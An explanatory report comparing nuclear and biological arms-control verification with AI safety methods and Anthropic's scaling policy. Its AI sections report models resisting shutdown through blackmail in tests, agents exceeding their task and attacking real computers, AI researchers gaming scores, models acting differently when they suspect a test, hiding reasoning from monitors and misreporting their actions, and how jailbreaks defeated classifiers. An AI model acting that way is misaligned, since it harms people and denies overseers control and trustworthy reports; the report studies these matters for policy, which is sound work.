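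The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion. Its monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). They record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, who supports the treaty, considers it more effective than the negotiators envisaged.

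Good verification has not been enough to bring the treaty into force. All 44 countries listed in it must ratify it first, and nine have either not done so or revoked their ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republican senators argued that other countries would cheat undetected and that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons. Better seismometers address much of the first objection but not the second.

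The delay also keeps the verification system incomplete, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of using a cavity to muffle it. China called this groundless. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events twelve seconds apart, too small for the CTBTO to determine their cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An on-site inspection might have revealed more.

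Tests this small can still be useful. Liang cites a 2012 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. According to the study, setting off an explosion in a hard-rock cavity could reduce its apparent yield by an estimated factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The study also judged that explosions between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs, while smaller ones would serve mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices.

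Even so, most countries have behaved as if the treaty were in force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the fifty years before it opened for signature and have announced fewer than a dozen since, the last by North Korea in 2017. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026), who runs the CTBTO, credits verification for this. The end of the Cold War explains it at least as well, since the United States and Russia had stopped testing before the monitoring network existed. The treaty has achieved a great deal without taking legal effect, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, which bound its members but achieved little.

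### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

Governments banned biological weapons even though they had no way to check compliance. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them for the United States, and Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, on which talks had stalled. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring such weapons. Tucker writes in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* that it "lacks any formal measures" to ensure that they comply. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

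Checking would have been difficult in any case. A factory can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons in the same tanks, and it can regrow a destroyed stockpile from a small sample. Seismometers, which can detect underground nuclear tests from abroad, can't detect this kind of work.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute,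 defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The convention thus failed to stop the country with the largest programme. Inspections might have helped. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 found strong signs of weapons work, although their hosts obstructed them. But they knew where to look because of Pasechnik, and routine inspectors would not have had his help.

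In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. It would have required declarations, on-site visits and investigations of suspected violations, according to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. On July 25, 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the United States rejected the draft and any further negotiation on it. American officials said the protocol would not make them more confident that others were complying, and that inspections could expose secrets from biodefence programmes and private companies.

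The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, later blamed some of the trouble on the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. He called it an "albatross" around the talks because many Western delegations had used it as their model (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Inspections suit chemical weapons better than biological ones, since a military stockpile of chemical weapons takes tons of material. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. Others thought the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments were holding out for terms that would weaken the convention.

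The lack of a trusted way to check compliance probably contributed to the protocol's failure, because the protocol's weaknesses gave the United States a reason to reject it. But the ban on biological weapons remained binding on every member of the treaty.

### Did governments ban only what they didn't want?

The lack of verification narrowed the 1963 treaty and left the biological convention open to secret violation, but did not prevent either agreement. The convention may be a poor test, however, because governments gave up weapons they considered nearly useless. There is good evidence that the United States saw them this way. Nixon's advisers regarded biological weapons as slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter an attack. By comparison, governments valued chemical weapons more and took another 21 years to agree on a ban, which provided for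 inspectors.

Some evidence counts against the sceptic's view. American trials at sea in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over large areas. American officials also feared that biological weapons would give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so they probably did not think the weapons were useless. The Soviet government clearly wanted biological weapons, and it gave up little by signing the treaty, because nobody could check whether it complied.

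Washington and London placed a low value on biological weapons, which explains why they accepted an unverified ban. They might not have accepted one for a weapon they relied on. But the Soviet example also suggests that verification can make a rule harder to adopt. A government that plans to cheat can sign a treaty that has no inspections, while inspections may put off even a government that intends to comply but has other secrets to protect. Khrushchev refused a full test ban partly because of the inspectors, and the United States later gave a similar reason for rejecting the biological weapons protocol.

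## AI alignment and evaluation: how well they work and what they cost

Seismologists could check their instruments against explosions of known size. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so it is harder to specify what a technical fix for AI would have to do or to tell whether one works.

Part of the danger comes from users who ask a model for help with harmful tasks, such as making a biological weapon. A fix has to block these requests, even when a user tries hundreds of different wordings, without blocking millions of harmless ones. Models can also act against their developers' intent without being asked to. To prevent this, training has to produce good behaviour in situations it never included. Before a model is released, evaluations should show how likely each kind of harm is in real use, which a test score alone does not establish.

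### Filters against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusal. Some companies therefore add classifiers, separate models that read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. The best-documented ones belong to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The system refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing power.

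A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a design in which a very small classifier checks the model's internal signals during every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. This cut the extra computing to about 1 percent and wrongful refusals to 0.05 percent.

Even at that error rate, most blocked requests would be harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 95 percent of those. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so a company could not reasonably ban everyone whose request was blocked.

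The 4.4 percent figure also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. Someone with 50 independent attempts, each with that chance of success, would have an 89 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one version of a trick usually stops the next. Results from human attackers are therefore more informative. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a "universal" jailbreak that worked on every question.

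The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) described an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The attack needs a great many attempts, which a company could notice by monitoring accounts as well as single conversations.

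Filters thus cost little and make misuse slower and more expensive. But they protect only models that a company runs on its own computers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

### Training models to behave well

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. The model, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that the engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of the safety examples had been ordinary chats, while the test let the model act by itself.

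Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful option in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
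| 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little unless the examples included good reasons. The most encouraging result came from training on advice, because the advice examples looked nothing like the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, yet the training changed how the model acted. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit.

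Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test can improve its score more than its behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

Another method changes what a model learns before it is trained on example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand, so examples of good behaviour alone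 evidently don't determine what a model learns from them.

Lindsey (2026), who heads a neighbouring team at Anthropic, gave a less optimistic assessment than *Teaching Claude Why* had seven months earlier. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gave no failure rate, but his judgement draws on more than one kind of test, and it followed incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

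The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over further than others. They did not expect this training to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how developers score it, and they acknowledged that their audits could not rule out catastrophic actions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub similarly considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

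### AI systems as alignment researchers

If alignment methods are immature, AI might speed up their development. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.

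The researchers scored a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each of three to five benchmarks, or standard tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 40 percent, but its geometric mean would be zero. This prevented the AI researchers from winning by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

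For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reported that the AI method closed 85 percent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20 percent.

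The contest was uneven because the humans submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human. Running five AI researchers for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early, mostly unaligned version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet wrote about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through heavy training on other tasks.

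The method needs a benchmark, and the most worrying failures may not have one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe), even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work. If people can't judge the research well, its errors can go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues did catch the AIs doing the research breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

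### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up for safety. It matters most when competitors don't make the same sacrifice. The court that reviewed the 1970 car exhaust limits had the same concern about Ford.

The measured computing overhead of misuse filters fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent within a year. Companies and governments can plan around such a figure.

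It is less certain how much alignment training reduces a model's abilities. An early Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), found that it lowered small models' scores on standard tests but not those of larger models. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to refuse harmful requests reduced their accuracy on reasoning problems, and that training on short refusals reduced it far more than training on worked-out answers. The loss therefore depends on the training method as well as the size of the model.

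Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Knowledge scores held up for eight of the ten problems and mathematics scores for seven, though the fix for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The ability to follow instructions declined most, with scores falling in all ten cases and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

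Each drop was within the margin of error, because a test of 200 prompts could reliably detect only a drop of about 11 to 13 points or more. But scores fell in all ten cases, which would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if the training had no effect and the cases were independent. They are not fully independent, since they share the same prompts and some of the same models, so the true probability is higher. The pattern still suggests that the training lowers small models' scores, though large commercial models may not show the same drop.

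### What a test score measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's basic method fits a curve:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 86 percent of tasks that take a person 90 minutes and fails about one in seven, even though these tasks are far shorter than its horizon.

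By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to test the best models well, and it had often guessed how long a person would take on the long tasks it did have. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to how METR analysed the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

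METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That is a problem for a rule with a fixed threshold, but a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current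 pace, and a regulator could allow for it by setting the threshold lower.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Scores on checkable tasks are also a poor measure of judgement. METR's staff found that none of the new evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

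Real-world risk depends on people and circumstances that a test leaves out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure directly how much AI helps people in practice. Models had been scoring well on written biology tests, so researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The work modelled the steps for producing a virus. The main steps were completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out that AI helps substantially, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

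Evidence from inside a company can be more relevant, but outsiders may be unable to check it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

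### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise an alignment evaluation. In one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in one, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The figure weakens good behaviour in tests as evidence, though it does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. Its true rate of harmful behaviour under those conditions is probably below 0.3 percent. But if it raised the possibility of a test in 960 of the runs, only 40 runs remain as evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion. No failures in 40 runs is consistent with a rate as high as 7 percent. Even those 40 may be misleading, because a model can process the possibility of a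 test without writing it down.

Experimental evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained a model, o3, not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from recognising the test.

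Car exhaust regulators have faced this problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official tests and fully turned on the emission controls only during those tests. Investigators could catch this by measuring exhaust on the road, but monitoring an AI model in real use is harder. A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas engineers wrote the Volkswagen software deliberately.

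Companies monitor AI agents, often by having a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. This works less well if the agent reasons without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor than its predecessor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Lindsey's team is working on an alternative that inspects a model's internal signals.

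### What a serious evaluation costs

Much of the cost of a capability evaluation is human labour. For HCAST, a set of 189 software and research tasks that METR built in 2025, skilled people made 563 attempts that took more than 1,500 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, this would cost at least $225,000. At the same rate, having three people attempt each of 50 longer tasks, at 27 hours per attempt, would cost about $600,000, not including the cost of testing a model. These prices are tolerable compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that developers spend on a frontier model.

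Time for testing is scarcer. The biology trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones it tested. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier.

Evaluations have also become dangerous to run. In the summer of 2026, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI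 development* (2026) adds that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, so a test just before release may come too late.

### Where each technique stands

Misuse filters come closest to being a ready fix. Several other techniques are in everyday use but do only part of the job.

| Technique | Readiness | Known cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | In commercial use | About 1% more computing; 0.05% wrongful refusals | Skilled attackers still get through; no protection for downloaded models |
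| Alignment training against known failures | In commercial use | Small amounts of data; loss of ability poorly measured | Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations |
| Alignment training that holds in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations | Partly demonstrated in experiments | Unknown | No test can confirm success |
| AI systems as alignment researchers | Prototype | About $4 an hour, plus chips | Needs a reliable benchmark |
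| Capability tests with checkable answers | In regular use | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for human comparisons | Models outgrow the tasks |
| Trials of real-world harm | Demonstrated | Months of work | Results arrive after newer models |
| Alignment tests | In regular use, but unreliable | No standard price | Models often suspect a test |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | In commercial use, but weakening | Computing for a second model | Models can solve more without writing it down |
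| Monitoring of internal signals | Early use and research | Low for simple filters; otherwise unknown | Researchers understand only some of the signals |

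## Anthropic's pledge to pause: a rule that depended on tests

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. The promise was part of the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so it isn't evidence of when governments act. But Anthropic adopted the policy before most of the safeguards it called for existed, and has published detailed accounts of what followed. The case is therefore a small test of what happens to a rule adopted before the technical fix and the necessary tests are ready.

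### How the pledge worked

The policy committed Anthropic to apply a stated set of safeguards, or stop, if a model reached a stated capability. Anthropic (2023) grouped these commitments into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy addressed catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people.

| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
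|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be useful | Training to refuse harmful requests; basic security |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or shows early signs of surviving on its own | Resistance to expert attackers; security against theft by criminals and terrorists |
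| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic had to have the security measures in place before training an ASL-3 model any further, and the misuse measures in place before releasing one.

The pledge depended on noticing a dangerous capability early. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. Suppose that danger began at 60 units, so the tests would give a warning from 10. A model that raised no alarm at 9.9 units would face its next test at 39.6, still well short of 60. The scheme worked as long as:

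growth between tests (4×) < safety margin (6×)

After a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless the safeguards were ready. It could resume once it had put them in place or shown that the warning was false.

Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs". In its announcement, the company said the threat of a pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues". This is the reasoning behind a technology-forcing rule, except that Anthropic was both the regulator and the regulated company.

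The pledge also had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the policy institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, Anthropic had told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

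### The safeguards of May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected with ASL-3 safeguards, though the company had not established that the model needed them. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the risk that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon: "We can't rule it out." By then the policy required stricter safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold. Yandell Henderson had wanted a similar burden of proof for leaded gasoline in 1925.

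The main protection against misuse was classifiers that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also describes more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, giving security staff time to notice.

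Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, believes the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy. It also got busy departments to cooperate on running the classifiers cheaply, dealing with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and making sure that partner companies used them too. Karnofsky is well informed but not neutral, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

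Anthropic (2026) judged that it had introduced these safeguards "at reasonable costs". It gave no total, but the claim is plausible for the classifiers, which soon needed very little extra computing power.

The classifiers are a fairly good example of technology forcing. The 2023 policy required a level of resistance to expert attack that no available product offered, and the research followed. Government testers still found universal jailbreaks, so the classifiers may have fallen short of the original wording, which ruled out release if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had made the requirement less specific in October 2024, much as regulators gave carmakers interim limits in 1973.

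The security measures are a weaker example, because many of them were already good practice elsewhere. Anthropic also narrowed the standard eight days before it released Opus 4, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. A forum post from that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticized the change. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, after consulting a trust it had set up to help oversee the company, whereas carmakers had needed Congress to loosen their limits.

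### When the tests stopped giving answers

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It dropped the figure from the policy and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold.

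By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low. But these tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial, probably the one with 153 novices, to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous and already out of date.

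Tests of whether AI could do Anthropic's own research had a similar problem. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Doubt about the test results did little harm at ASL-3 because Anthropic could simply apply the safeguards as a precaution. At the next levels, the precaution might have been to stop for years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding would have badly damaged the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, an uncertain test can trigger a minor precaution much more easily than a highly disruptive one, especially when the company that would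 have to take the precaution also interprets the test.

### Three reasons for withdrawing the pledge

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons for the change.

The first reason was that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but it could not make a strong public case from results it was unsure about itself. The second reason was the political climate. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway with the US federal government.

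The third reason was that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had defined a security level, SL5, that would protect a model's weights from top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would be capable enough to need protection from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

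Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

Of the three reasons, the lack of strong enough security comes closest to supporting the claim that rules have to wait for a technical fix. But the 2023 policy already called for a pause if safeguards were missing. Anthropic could have kept that pledge without inventing anything, though it would have had to let its competitors move ahead.

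### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It now recommends security against state hackers for the industry, but says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

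The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to find jailbreaks as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders who attack its biological weapons classifiers for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. Nonbinding goals can apparently motivate safety work without the threat of a pause, at least when they are achievable, though here Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

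Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, lists four sets of later changes.

| Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| April 2 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| April 29 | The oversight trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report |
| May 26 | New threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons |
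| July 8 | AI research threshold revised again; only some employees, at least 200, see completely unredacted reports |

Anthropic wrote in July that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast, probably because of automated research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

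Even people with inside access could not say exactly when Anthropic crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already passed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected progress.

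Crossing the line now commits Anthropic to security projects, closer monitoring of its own research and an outside review. It no longer requires a pause, although the company chose to delay a training run later that month.

### Was the real problem competition?

Critics of the change can point to the policy itself, which attributes the change to "a collective action problem." If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone. Williams and Freund consider this the company's main justification, and no improvement in biology tests would have removed it.

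Karnofsky gives more weight to flaws in the old design, but he largely confirms that competition mattered. He thinks it is bad for responsible companies to slow down when others won't, and he never saw a voluntary pause as one of the policy's main goals. He also expected some companies close behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, held all carmakers to the same limits.

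Better measurement could have helped indirectly, since clear proof of danger might have persuaded governments to restrict every company. Karnofsky thought that pausing without such proof would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". But even clear proof may not have persuaded governments. Good seismic monitoring was available for almost thirty years before they agreed to a full nuclear test ban.

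The evidence suggests that Anthropic gave up the promise to pause because of competition, and that its thresholds failed to alarm anyone else because of poor measurement.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and publish nothing in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also argue that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

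Karnofsky's experience in policy discussions supports the weak claim about ready fixes. He found that policymakers cared "enormously" about which safety practices were feasible without slowing the industry down, and he expects governments to be much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company does yet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that tests stopped

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed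 within its authorised limits, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

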